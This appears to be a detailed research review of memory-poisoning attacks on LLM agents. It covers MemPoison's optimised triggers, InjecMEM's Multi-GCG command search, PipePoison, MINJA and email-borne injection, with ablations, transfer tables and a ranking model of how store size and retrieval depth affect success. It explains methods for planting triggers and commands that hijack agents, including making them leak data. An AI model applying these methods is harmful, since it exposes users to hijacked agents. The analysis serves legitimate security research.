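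The linking statement, which GPT-4 writes without gradient optimisation, contributes more to MemPoison's success than any of the losses. Without it, the agent still stored the trigger and payload about half the time, but no triggered query retrieved the poisoned entry. This version placed the full method's optimised trigger next to the payload, so even a good trigger fails here if the extractor separates the two. On A-Mem, the same version had some success, between 0.10 and 0.18.

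Removing the entity loss lowered injection by 5 to 12 points but retrieval by 26 to 54. This fits with the agent having stored a reworded trigger that matched the query less well. However, the published search uses the gradient of this loss to shortlist candidates. The researchers must have chosen candidates in some other way when they removed the loss, and part of the drop may come from that change.

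Of the three losses, removing concentration had the largest effect, cutting average end-to-end success from 0.93 to 0.35. In AgentPoison's ablation, retrieval success fell most without the loss that pushes triggered queries away from benign entries. Several differences between the methods could explain why the results differ. For example, MemPoison's attacker plants a single entry, and a triggered query has to be close to that entry for it to rank first.

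Triggers of three tokens worked best. A single token was easy to store but gave low retrieval because it changed the embedding too little to work consistently across texts. With four or five tokens, injection, retrieval and end-to-end success all fell, and Wang and colleagues found that the extractor paraphrased or compressed these longer triggers more often. In attacks such as GASLITE, which target verbatim stores, extra tokens mostly help the attacker, so extraction greatly limits the triggers the search can use.

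Triggers resembling a location, a person or an organisation all did better than one optimised for no entity type, which had retrieval and end-to-end rates of about 0.72 and 0.68. In the failed cases, the researchers saw that the extractor treated this trigger as loosely connected words and rewrote them as a more fluent phrase.

### Other language models and a deployed agent

Across seven language models, end-to-end success ranged from 0.82 with Qwen3-max to 0.95 with GPT-4o-mini. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.85. Wang and colleagues report that in these tests the model only answered queries, and the memory system handled storage separately.

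The results were different on Hermes, an open-source agent in which the same model also decides what to store. The researchers presented the payload as the user's medical preference, opened a new session and asked questions containing the trigger.

| Model on Hermes | Injection | End-to-end | End-to-end ÷ injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
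| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training may protect an agent better when the model decides what to store than when it answers from memory. The fall in the injection rate against Claude, from 0.92 in the earlier test to 0.20, supports this. But the attack's success rate after injection also fell, from 96% (0.88/0.92) to 60% (0.12/0.20). The payload and the agent software changed too, so comparing the two tests doesn't isolate the model's effect.

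The Hermes results also provide little evidence about the optimised trigger. Wang and colleagues report no retrieval rate for this agent and no results for questions without the trigger, which would show whether it made any difference.

### Attention and embedding geometry

To explain why the trigger works inside the encoder, Wang and colleagues placed the optimised trigger in front of one query and plotted how much attention each token received in the last layer of MiniLM. Attention weights determine how much each token's representation draws on the other tokens. Adding the trigger shifted attention from the query's own key words to the trigger tokens.

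Some of that shift is unavoidable because each token's attention weights add up to one. In a query of ten tokens, the average token receives a tenth of the attention. Adding any three tokens lowers the average share to a thirteenth, a drop of 23%. A fair test would compare the trigger with an ordinary place name of the same length, each placed in front of many queries. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one layer can't represent the whole computation, but a single query also can't establish their conclusion that the trigger "systematically reshapes" the embeddings.

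The evidence on embedding geometry is broader. The researchers took 2,000 benign texts, made a version of each with the trigger, and compared the MiniLM embeddings. The texts with the trigger formed a compact cluster well apart from the benign texts, as the attack requires. Their cosine similarities with one another were much higher than with the benign texts.

The texts with the trigger all share the same few words and a similar construction, which would make them more similar to one another even with an arbitrary name, so the plots do not show that the optimisation caused their similarity. The comparison also uses the statements as written, whereas a real search compares a query with whatever the extractor stored. The ablation is better evidence for the losses. Retrieval on the personal agent fell from 0.98 to 0.56 without the concentration loss and to 0.78 without the isolation loss.

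Wang and colleagues also found that the trigger worked on many encoders besides the one they optimised it for, and more often on those with crowded embedding spaces. But crowding can't be essential, because the clear cluster in their plots comes from MiniLM, one of the least crowded encoders they examined.

### Getting the entry in and the trigger into a query

In every successful test of MemPoison's retrieval, the query must contain the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could submit such a query, adapt the trigger to phrases the victim already uses, or hide it in a webpage or document that the victim asks the agent to process. Their experiments do not measure how often any of these methods would work, because the trigger was put directly into the queries.

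Whether a trigger hidden in a document works depends on when the agent searches its memory. In *MemoryDojo*, the agent retrieves entries before each task using only the user's request, so a trigger in a webpage it opens afterwards would come too late to affect that search. The trigger could work if the agent searches again while reading, or if the user pastes the document into the request.

Attacks without a trigger avoid this problem by targeting a topic. PipePoison, by Zang and colleagues, uses no gradients. It runs candidate texts through the attacker's own copies of agents with memory, identifies whether storage, retrieval or use fails most, and has a language model revise the text accordingly. On 12 combinations of agent and memory system, with the attacker's copy matching the victim's setup, it achieved the attacker's outcome in 73.4% of cases on average, compared with 54.3% for the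 best of six earlier attacks, which did not include MemPoison. The poisoned entry has to compete with other entries to be retrieved for ordinary queries about its topic, which is harder than matching a trigger but doesn't require access to the query.

MemPoison's attacker also needs a way to write to someone else's memory, either through a store that several people share or through outside content that the agent reads. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) showed that email can serve as such content. Their attack, GhostWriter, sends the victim an ordinary-looking email, and an agent that monitors the inbox automatically processes it. Across five agents, about 98% of the planted payloads entered memory and about 60% later took effect.

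Wang and colleagues describe the same route but tested injection through conversation, where the planted statement is the whole message. If the statement were in a webpage or a set of search results, the extractor might select other content instead. Zang and colleagues measured this effect for PipePoison and found that when a tool returned ten items instead of one, the share of payloads that reached memory fell from 75–83% to 52–61%. An attacker who can only plant a sentence in a longer document may therefore get lower injection rates than the 0.94 to 0.98 reported for MemPoison on Mem0.

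## 2026: optimising a planted instruction for prompts that keep changing

Once an agent has retrieved a poisoned entry, its language model still has to act on it. Conditional attack success measures how often that happens, and an attacker can optimise for it separately by searching for words that make a chosen output more likely, instead of words that move an embedding. GCG does this when the attacker knows the full prompt. But an agent with memory assembles its prompt later, from the new query, recent messages and the entries it retrieves, so the attacker has to choose the words without knowing what will surround them. Tian and colleagues designed InjecMEM for this situation.

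### Why one prompt is a poor guide

Suppose an attacker has planted an entry about health. In the first week, a user asks about a stiff neck, and the entry is the second of three memories in a 400-word prompt. Three months later, someone asks about a cough, and the entry is the seventh of ten in a 1,900-word prompt. A search that used only the first prompt may have found tokens that work because of the sentence just before them, or because the prompt ends soon afterwards. In the second prompt, a different sentence comes before them and more text follows.

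Research on jailbreaks also suggests that position matters. *SlotGCG* (2026) tried optimised tokens at every possible place in 50 prompts. The best place varied from prompt to prompt and was never the end, where GCG normally puts the tokens.

### A topical part and a command

InjecMEM plants a message with two parts, the first of which is meant to get the record retrieved. Tian and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the encoder, so they write this part without gradients. It names a topic, such as health, and mentions many of the things people ask about within it. This raises the cosine similarity and keyword overlap that MemoryOS uses. It also places the record near the middle of the topic, much as Zhong and colleagues aimed each passage at the mean of a cluster of queries. An ordinary paragraph about the topic did almost as well for the first query after the injection (58.1% retrieval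 against 61.4%), but it fell far behind as the memory grew.

The record matches a whole topic, so later users do not have to include a trigger. By contrast, the record planted by MINJA, the attack in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), takes effect only when a later query contains a particular term. MINJA plants this record through a series of progressively shorter queries.

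The second part is a short command, which the attacker optimises to produce the target output. A long command could make the record less similar to queries about the topic, but this effect was small in the tests. When BadChain's much longer text replaced the command, retrieval for the first query fell from 61.4% to 57.4%.

### Averaging over prompts and positions

The search method for the command is called Multi-GCG. The attacker first writes several surrogate prompts, which imitate prompts the agent might build, and picks positions in each where the planted record could appear. Let c be the command, y the target output, and C_ip(c) surrogate prompt i with the command inserted at position p. Multi-GCG minimises

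L(c) = −(1/|B|) Σ log P(y | C_ip(c)),

where the sum runs over a random batch B of prompt–position pairs. With a single pair, this is GCG's loss.

The table illustrates the effect of averaging with invented probabilities of the target output for two commands, each placed in three different prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
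| Command X | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 2.37 |
| Command Y | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

An attacker who optimised on prompt 1 alone would choose X. Over all three prompts, Y has the lower average loss, because a probability close to zero gives a very large loss (6.9 for X in prompt 3). X would produce the target more often over these prompts, so choosing Y gives up some average success for consistency. That is sensible if the attacker expects prompts unlike any of the three, since X can fail completely in a new context, as it does in prompt 3.

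Averaging also changes which tokens reach the shortlist. The gradient of an average loss is the average of the separate gradients, so if a token helps in one prompt and does equal harm in another, the two effects cancel out.

Multi-GCG also differs from GCG in letting each candidate replace several tokens at once. In the earlier two-token example, such a search could go directly from AA to BB. The gradient predicts the combined effect of several replacements less reliably than the effect of one, but the search still runs the model on every candidate and keeps the one with the lowest true loss.

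Averaging over contexts predates InjecMEM. Wallace and colleagues averaged gradients over many inputs in 2019. *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) summed gradients over many combinations of user instruction and outside data, because here too the attacker cannot know either in advance. NeuralExec, an attack that *SecAlign* (2024) describes and tests, optimised one reusable prefix and suffix over hundreds of samples. Multi-GCG adds the variation in position and length that comes with a memory.

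Averaging can take a lot of computing time. When Hofer and colleagues optimised one GCG text over 18 combinations of user task and malicious goal, a run took 21.9 hours on one GPU, compared with 1.5 hours for a single combination. Multi-GCG limits the computation by using only a sample of the prompt–position pairs at each step.

It also needs few surrogate prompts. Tian and colleagues wrote 13, ranging from 372 to 1,958 words, and used five in their main tests. They report that any five to ten gave similar results, possibly because all the surrogate prompts share the layout of MemoryOS's real prompts. They found this layout by getting the agent to repeat part of its own prompt. This takes at least one conversation besides the one that plants the record, so the claim that InjecMEM needs only a single interaction applies to the planting and not the preparation. An attacker could do the preparation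 on their own copy of the software.

### Results on MemoryOS and MemGPT

The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. Tian and colleagues filled the memory with synthetic conversations on 19 subjects and planted one record about the target subject. They then added conversations on other subjects and asked roughly 50 questions about the target subject. They repeated this for every subject with ten random seeds. The target output was a fixed, insulting refusal to answer any question, which they chose because it gives no harmful information. An attack succeeded if the response contained this refusal.

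| | Retrieval | Conditional success | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | 46.5% | 76.6% | 35.6% |
| MemGPT | 37.2% | 48.6% | 18.1% |

Each end-to-end rate is the product of the other two rates. The retrieval rate for MemoryOS equals the mean of three published rates, for the first query, the first 10 queries and the first 50 queries after the injection, so it would be different with other cut-offs.

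Tian and colleagues reused the command they had optimised for MemoryOS on MemGPT, where its conditional success was lower. They attribute the drop to MemGPT's different format for retrieved entries. If they are right, varying the contents of the surrogate prompts makes a command only partly robust to a change of layout, and an attacker who optimised on MemGPT's own layout might do better.

The synthetic conversations were short and stayed on one subject, unlike many real ones. In a smaller test, the researchers filled the memory with conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. Over three seeds, conditional success was 71.1% for health and 67.5% for finance, slightly below the main result. End-to-end success was 46.0% for health and 40.7% for finance. These two figures are higher than 35.6% because they cover only the first query after the injection, when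 retrieval is most likely.

The tests provide little evidence of how much the search depends on luck. Tian and colleagues publish one optimised command for each model, so the ten seeds seem to vary the memory and the queries more than the command. Both memory systems also keep the original text of an interaction. A system that rewrites text before storing it could destroy the command, as extraction did with AgentPoison's trigger. Tian and colleagues leave that case to future work.

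### Why the other attacks scored zero

Tian and colleagues compared Multi-GCG with ordinary GCG, BadChain and direct prompt injection, which tells the model what to output. They gave all three alternatives the same kind of topical part. The agent retrieved their records nearly as often as InjecMEM's, but conditional success was 0.0% for all three.

For GCG, this fits the argument about fixed prompts, because the researchers optimised it on one surrogate prompt. But Multi-GCG used five prompts, varied positions and a search that could replace several tokens at once. Without a test that adds these one at a time, it is unclear which made the difference.

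The zero for direct prompt injection is more surprising. Tian and colleagues suggest that long, mixed prompts weaken an instruction in the middle. However, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *LongPIBench* that plain instructions often work in much longer texts. They hid them in papers, CVs, email threads and code changes of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The table shows how often the model did what the attacker wanted.

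| | Papers | CVs | Emails | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no attack | 2% | 8% | 0% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, plain instruction | 100% | 58% | 91% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no attack | 3% | 7% | 0% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain instruction | 100% | 100% | 21% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one GCG text for all documents | 100% | 100% | 71% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GCG for each document | 100% | 100% | 81% | 92% |

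Length alone therefore can't explain InjecMEM's zeros. A single optimised text also worked across many documents, which supports the idea that one command can cover varied contexts. The benefit of optimisation is less certain, because a hand-written message that claimed to come from an authority reached 70% on emails and 87% on code with Llama-3.1-8B, almost the same as the reusable GCG text. Liu and colleagues give different figures in their tests of defences, where what should be the same message, model and documents reached 97% and 94% with no defence. They report those same figures elsewhere for Qwen3-8B, so one set may be labelled with the wrong model.

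The two studies' results likely differ in part because they define success differently. Liu and colleagues counted, for example, any rating of 8 or 9 for a paper. InjecMEM's target is a complete fixed sentence, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a 20-token target, lowering each token's probability from 0.98 to 0.80 lowers the probability of the whole sentence from about 67% to 1%. A planted instruction could therefore influence the model noticeably and still score zero. The settings also differ. An agent's prompt presents the planted text as part of an old conversation and puts a new question after it, whereas Liu and colleagues' models were reading a document they had been asked to assess.

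The stored record may also have helped Multi-GCG independently of the tokens it found. MemoryOS stores the attacker's message together with the agent's reply. In the successful attack that Tian and colleagues print, both the reply and the memory system's summary were already the target output. When the agent retrieved the record, its prompt therefore contained an example of the agent answering a health question as the attacker wanted. The model may have been partly copying its earlier answer. Running the attack again with the reply removed from the record would show how well the command works by itself.

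A model can give a fixed sentence in answer to any question, but whether it carries out an action the attacker wants also depends on what the user later requests. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) planted an instruction to forward information to an outside address. In the original test, the user later asked the agent only to draft an email, while in a follow-up the user asked it to draft and send one. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent leaked the information in 11 of the 17 follow-up runs where its memory held the instruction without any reservation. It never did so in the 23 runs where the memory held a warning, a request to verify, or no mention of the address. The follow-up used a single prompt, written after the first results were known, so it is only suggestive. But it shows how the rate of harmful actions can be low because the user's request gave the agent no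 reason to send anything.

### From one language model to another

Multi-GCG needs white-box access to the agent's language model, so an attacker without that access can use it only if a command optimised on another model also works on the agent's. Tian and colleagues first tested this within the Qwen2.5 family. The table gives conditional success for a command optimised on the 7B model alone and for one optimised on the 1.5B and 7B models together.

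| Model attacked | Optimised on 7B | Optimised on 1.5B and 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 75.6% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 0.0% | 36.8% |
| 14B | 0.0% | 64.2% |

The command optimised on the 7B model failed completely on smaller and larger models in the same family. Joint optimisation averages the loss over models as well as prompts and keeps the candidate with the lowest average. To save time, it takes the gradient from only one model at each step, alternating between the two. Joint optimisation made the command five points less successful on the 7B model but made it work on two models that the search had not used. Tian and colleagues tried only one pair of models, so it isn't clear how the choice of models affects the gain.

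The result for the fine-tuned model matters because many companies adapt an open model instead of training their own. The fine-tuning here was light, using 1,000 examples and training only a small set of added weights. Heavier training might change the model enough to stop the command from working.

Models from different families split text into different tokens, which makes it harder to optimise one command for all of them at once. Tian and colleagues keep the command as ordinary text, convert the gradient scores from one model's vocabulary to another's wherever a token has an exact counterpart, and then score each candidate text on every model. They compared this method with placing three separately optimised commands one after another.

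| Command | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised on the model attacked | 78.4% | 69.7% | 76.8% |
| Jointly optimised on Qwen and Mistral | 70.5% | 43.2% | 0.0% |
| Three commands in a row | 78.2% | 66.3% | 75.4% |

The jointly optimised command was much weaker on Mistral than one made for Mistral alone, and it never worked on Llama. Placing the single-model commands one after another lost at most 3.4 points. This makes sense if Multi-GCG works as intended, because each command should tolerate unrelated text around it, including the other two commands. The attacker still needs white-box access to every targeted model, and the method does nothing against any other model.

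Hofer and colleagues found more transfer within a model family. They optimised GCG texts on Qwen3-4B, kept runs that had worked, and tried them on larger Qwen3 models. The success rate of texts optimised for a single task fell from 61.3% on the original model to 24.7% on the 32B version. For texts optimised over many tasks, it fell only from 47.5% to 36.0%, so averaging over tasks may also help texts transfer to new models. Some of this success may have come from the plain statement of the attacker's goal in the middle of each text. On Qwen3-4B, a plain instruction with no optimised tokens succeeded in about a quarter of the Slack tests.

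Outside the family, the same texts succeeded in less than 2% of cases on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but texts optimised over many tasks succeeded in 7.7% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The direction of transfer can also matter. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that jailbreak texts transferred more easily from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2, which it describes as the more strongly aligned model.

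### Optimising the response without gradients

It is also unclear how much the gradient helps Multi-GCG. Hofer and colleagues ran GCG on Qwen3-4B with randomly chosen replacement tokens and left everything else the same. The random version succeeded in about 33% of cases and the gradient version in about 25%. They suggest that the loss in these tasks is too irregular for the gradient to be useful. In retrieval, however, Su and colleagues found that the gradient helped, and that it helped a great deal on some encoders. Nobody has published the same test for Multi-GCG. If random tokens worked as well there, the attacker would need only the probability that the model assigns to the target output. This requires less than white-box access, but many commercial services don't reveal that probability.

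For closed models, recent attacks on memory use a language model to revise the text, and they too test it under varied conditions. PipePoison, by Zang and colleagues, optimises one text across several combinations of agent, memory system and model. On combinations not used in the optimisation, it beat the best earlier attack by 16 percentage points. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol revise planted instructions aimed at agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol received a description of the memory system and feedback from practice runs. The final text was the one that influenced the largest share of later tasks in those runs without disrupting the agent's ordinary work too much. This raised attack success by about 2% to 31%. Unlike Multi-GCG, both methods produce ordinary sentences, so they don't depend on an exact sequence of tokens surviving in memory.

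## 2024 to 2026: how the number of stored entries changes attack success

An agent retrieves only a few entries for each query, so any entry that ordinary users add could be retrieved instead of the poisoned one. The effect on attack success varies widely. One attack succeeded almost as often with 7,000 benign entries in the store as with 1,000, while another's success rate fell from 62% to under 7% when researchers added six benign entries.

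Four quantities help explain the difference: the total number of benign entries, the number of benign entries relevant to the query, the number of poisoned entries, and k, the number of entries the agent retrieves. Many experiments change more than one at once.

### A simple ranking model

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose a store contains one poisoned entry and N benign entries, and each benign entry has a probability p of matching the query better than the poisoned one, independently of the others. The poisoned entry ranks first if none of the N entries beats it:

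P(first) = (1 − p)^N

With top-k retrieval, the agent also retrieves the poisoned entry if a few benign entries beat it, as long as there are no more than k − 1 of them:

P(top k) = Σᵢ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N − i), for i from 0 to k − 1

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i entries out of N.

| | N = 1,000 | N = 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks first, p = 0.001 | 37% | 0.09% |
| Ranks first, p = 0.00001 | 99% | 93% |
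| In the top 5, p = 0.001 | 99.6% | 17% |

The same growth in the store nearly eliminates the attack in the first row but barely affects the one in the second. This is because pN, the average number of benign entries that rank above the poisoned one, rises from 1 to 7 in the first row but only from 0.01 to 0.07 in the second. Optimising a trigger or a planted text for retrieval lowers p, so a well-optimised entry can still be retrieved from a much larger store.

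The third row has the same p as the first, but the agent retrieves five entries, so it still retrieves the poisoned entry when as many as four benign entries rank above it. With 1,000 benign entries, an average of only one ranks above it. With 7,000, the average is seven, so the agent usually doesn't retrieve the poisoned entry.

### Why relevant entries matter more than the total

The model gives every benign entry the same chance of outranking the poisoned one, but entries related to the query are much more likely to do so. Suppose a store has 10 related entries that each outrank the poisoned entry with probability 0.2, and 10,000 unrelated entries that each do so with probability 0.000001. The poisoned entry outranks all the unrelated entries 99% of the time, but all the related ones only 10.7% of the time. It ranks first in about 10.6% of cases, and deleting all 10,000 unrelated entries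 would raise this by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Related entries also aren't independent, because similar texts have similar embeddings. If one entry about flights ranks above the poisoned entry, others probably do too. In the extreme case, a store contains 1,000 copies of the same entry, with p = 0.001. Either all the copies rank above the poisoned entry or none does, so the poisoned entry ranks first 99.9% of the time, instead of the 37% expected under independence. When the copies rank higher, they fill the top five, so retrieving five entries instead of one doesn't help the attacker.

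The value of p also varies between queries. Suppose it is 0.002 for half of the queries and zero for the rest, which still averages 0.001. The poisoned entry then ranks first for 57% of queries with 1,000 benign entries and 50% with 7,000. As the store grows, the poisoned entry soon stops ranking first for queries that benign entries can match better, but it still ranks first for the others. A measured success rate can therefore fall quickly at first and then level off, so extrapolating from a small store to a large one is risky.

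### From four entries to 23,000

Chen and colleagues ran into the problem of small stores when they tested AgentPoison, so they enlarged the health-record agent's memory from four entries to 700. In the ranking model, a poor trigger with p = 0.1 puts the poisoned entry first 66% of the time against four rivals and almost never against 700. Tests on a nearly empty memory therefore can't distinguish a good trigger from a poor one.

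AgentPoison's own trigger still achieved an average retrieval rate of 62.0% with one poisoned entry. Chen and colleagues used a four-token trigger in this experiment and report at least 90% accuracy on plain queries. Of their three agents, only the driving agent is that accurate, so they probably used its memory of about 23,000 records. If so, p is about 0.00002 under the ranking model.

A single poisoned entry can meet Chen and colleagues' strict retrieval rule only when k = 1, so either k was 1 in this experiment or they counted success differently.

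Their main results do not show how store size affects the attack, because the agents, the trigger lengths and the number of poisoned entries also differed.

### MINJA and six correct records

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* describes MINJA, a gradient-free attack by an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory. Each record in the memory contains a query and the reasoning the agent followed to answer it. When the agent gets a new query, it retrieves records of similar queries as examples. The attacker picks two terms, such as two patient IDs, and wants the agent to look up the second patient whenever someone asks about the first.

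The attacker can't write the agent's reasoning directly, so they append a false justification to an ordinary query about the first patient. The agent then produces reasoning that connects the two patients. User feedback determines whether the agent keeps a record, and the attacker gives that feedback. The attacker sends more queries, each with less of the added text, while the agent copies the false reasoning from its stored records. The last record pairs the false reasoning with a query that closely resembles what a real user might ask.

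MINJA got its malicious records into memory in 98.2% of attempts on average and produced the false reasoning in 76.8%, across agents for web shopping, health records and general questions. The attacker never alters the real user's query, so the malicious records have to compete for retrieval with any correct records about the same patient.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of those correct records. Their health-record agent compares queries by edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another) rather than by embeddings. They used one pair of patients and one final question, about the length of an intensive care stay, and wrote 50 versions of the attacker's added text.

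At first the memory was empty, the attacker sent two queries, and the agent retrieved up to three records. The researchers then repeated the attack with six correct records already in memory. Four were general medical queries and only two concerned the first patient. Finally, they doubled the number of attack queries and raised the retrieval limit, k. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

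| Correct records | Attack queries | k | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Sunil and colleagues attribute the drop to the text of the records. The final question mentions only the first patient, while the attacker's queries also contain the second patient's ID. A short, correct query about the first patient is therefore closer to the final question by edit distance. Sending four attack queries instead of two made no real difference, probably because the extra records were no closer to the final question.

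The last row also suggests that correct records weaken the attack after retrieval. The six correct records and four attack records total ten, so the agent retrieved the whole memory if it held nothing else. In that case, GPT-4o-mini had every attack record in its prompt but followed them only 38% of the time, compared with 62% when the memory started empty and every attack record was also in the prompt. The correct records probably account for much of this gap, because they gave the model examples of the right reasoning.

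The Llama results are harder to interpret. Sunil and colleagues cleared the memory between attacks in the first test but let queries accumulate in the later ones, so the model may have had more than six correct examples. Some of the rates also don't fit the stated design, since 6.67% can't come from 50 runs, though it could be 3 out of 45. Even so, the fall from 62% to 6.7% for GPT-4o-mini is far too large to be chance.

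They argue that the attack would be much harder in a real hospital system with millions of records. This may be true for a patient with a long history, but a new patient may have no correct records, however large the system is.

### Adding thousands of ordinary entries

MemPoison, whose triggers survive memory extraction, is the clearest example of an attack that store size barely affects. Wang and colleagues planted one poisoned entry and increased the number of benign entries from 1,000 to 7,000. The poisoned entry ranked first for more than 95% of triggered queries at every size tested, while accuracy on queries without the trigger stayed at about 90%. In the ranking model, 95% at 7,000 entries means p is at most about 0.000007. AgentPoison, MINJA and a trigger made of random name-like tokens all had lower retrieval rates in the same experiment.

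MemPoison's result mainly reflects the total number of entries. Ordinary entries don't contain the trigger, so adding thousands of them creates few that closely match a triggered query. A harder test would add benign entries that contain the same name as the trigger, or a similar one. This could happen in practice, since Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker might adapt the trigger to phrases the victim already uses. A familiar phrase is more likely to appear in a query, but it is also more likely to appear in genuine entries in the victim's memory.

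### Repeated queries about one topic

InjecMEM's record matches a whole topic instead of a trigger, so it competes for retrieval with every ordinary entry on that topic. Tian and colleagues measured how often MemoryOS retrieved the record over about 50 successive queries. The table compares their broad topical passage with an ordinary paragraph on the same topic.

| | First query | First 10 queries | First 50 queries |
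|---|---|---|---|
| InjecMEM | 61.4% | 42.6% | 35.4% |
| Ordinary paragraph | 58.1% | 25.2% | 8.8% |

These rates are cumulative, so they understate the decline. An average of 42.6% over the first 10 queries and 35.4% over the first 50 implies about 33.6% for queries 11 to 50. For the ordinary paragraph, the same calculation gives only 4.7%. InjecMEM's passage is broad, which probably helps it match later queries that have little in common with the first.

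Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to a growing number of interactions on the target topic, although the conversations they added after planting the record were all about other subjects. The interactions on the target topic presumably came from the test itself, since the agent logs each query and its answer. By the fiftieth query, the memory could contain 49 new records on the topic, along with many more on other subjects.

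MemoryOS's two-stage retrieval fits this explanation, because after it selects the right segment of memory, the poisoned record competes mainly with other exchanges on the same topic. Repeating the test without logging the queries would show how much of the decline the logged queries cause.

The decline also varied by subject. For agriculture, retrieval fell from 75.4% on the first query to an average of 47.2% over 50 queries. For finance, it fell from 52.4% to 30.2%. Finance started much lower, so an average over all subjects may not represent any one of them well.

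### Competing with the correct answer

PipePoison also targets a topic but uses no gradients. Zang and colleagues tested it on a memory filled with benign entries that included the correct answers to the test questions, so the attack had to compete with especially relevant entries. They varied the memory's size from 100 to 3,000 entries, with k = 5, in four settings. In one, the attacker had optimised the text on a copy of the victim's setup. In the other three, the victim's agent and memory system, its models, or both differed from those the attacker had used.

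Store size had little effect on whether the planted text got into memory, but the text was retrieved less often from larger stores. Retrieval fell most, from 99% to 77%, when the victim's language and embedding models were different. Across the four settings, the attack produced the intended behaviour in 67–73% of cases with 1,000 benign entries and 59–69% with 3,000.

The setting with the largest drop gives a rough check on the ranking model. With p = 0.0011, the model reproduces the 77% retrieval rate at 3,000 entries but predicts 99.5% at 1,000, where Zang and colleagues measured 86%. Retrieval fell earlier than a single value of p predicts, as would be expected if the planted text faced stronger competition for some queries than for others.

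Another of their experiments comes close to isolating the effect of relevance. They ran the agent for 100 more sessions after the attack and used a retrieval method that gives older entries less weight. The attack succeeded in 57–66% of cases when the new memories were unrelated to its topic, and in 49–59% when they were related. Both conditions had the same number of sessions and treated older entries the same way, so the difference probably comes from relevance.

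### Planting more than one entry

An attacker can respond to competition from benign entries by planting more poisoned ones. In a store of 8,000 benign entries, Wang and colleagues found that MemPoison's retrieval rate was high with one poisoned entry and reached 100% with two. AgentPoison and MINJA needed more poisoned entries to get similar results. Chen and colleagues planted few poisoned entries in their comparison because the differences between attacks became harder to see as the number grew.

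The benefit of extra entries depends on how different they are from each other. Suppose each of three poisoned entries is retrieved for 60% of queries. If the retrievals are independent, at least one entry is retrieved for 1 − 0.4³ = 94% of queries. If the entries are identical, they all miss the same queries, so the rate stays at 60%. Corpus poisoning gains from extra passages partly because the attacker aims each one at a different group of queries. Copies can still help an attacker who needs to fill all k places, as Chen and colleagues' strict rule requires.

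More poisoned entries can also make an attack more noticeable by lowering the agent's accuracy on plain queries. In Wang and colleagues' test of MINJA, that accuracy was about 50% with one poisoned record and below 20% with four, because plain queries often retrieved the malicious records too. With MemPoison, accuracy stayed at about 90%.

The poisoned share of a store, which papers often report, is a poor predictor of attack success. In the ranking model with p = 0.001, one poisoned entry among 1,000 benign ones ranks first 37% of the time. Seven identical poisoned entries among 7,000 benign ones make up the same share, but a poisoned entry ranks first only 0.09% of the time.

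### Why a larger k first helps the attack and then dilutes it

Raising k makes the poisoned entry more likely to be retrieved, but it also puts more benign entries in the prompt, where they may contradict the poisoned one. The next table illustrates this with one poisoned entry and 3,000 benign ones, where each benign entry outranks the poisoned one with probability 0.001. The retrieval rates come from the ranking model. The conditional success rates (how often the agent follows the poisoned entry after retrieving it) are invented.

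| k | Retrieval | Conditional success | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 42% | 85% | 36% |
| 5 | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 55% | 55% |
| 20 | 100% | 35% | 35% |

Retrieving more entries (a higher k) makes the agent more likely to retrieve the poisoned entry, but makes the attack less likely to succeed once that entry is retrieved. Up to k = 5, the first effect is much larger. By k = 10, the agent almost always retrieves the poisoned entry, so retrieving more entries can only dilute its influence.

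Experiments have found both effects. When Zang and colleagues raised k, the number of entries retrieved, from 1 to 9 in a store of 1,000 benign entries, PipePoison's end-to-end success rose from 34–39% at k = 1 to 67–73% at k = 5 and changed little after that. In Sunil and colleagues' test, success was still rising at k = 10, but their agent had probably run out of records to retrieve.

Wang and colleagues planted five poisoned entries and found that the success of the attacks they compared with MemPoison peaked at around k = 5 and then fell. Up to that point, a larger k could bring in more poisoned entries, but once the agent had retrieved all five, any others had to be benign. The peak can come at a k higher than the number of poisoned entries if benign entries outrank some of the poisoned ones, because the agent then needs a larger k to retrieve them all.

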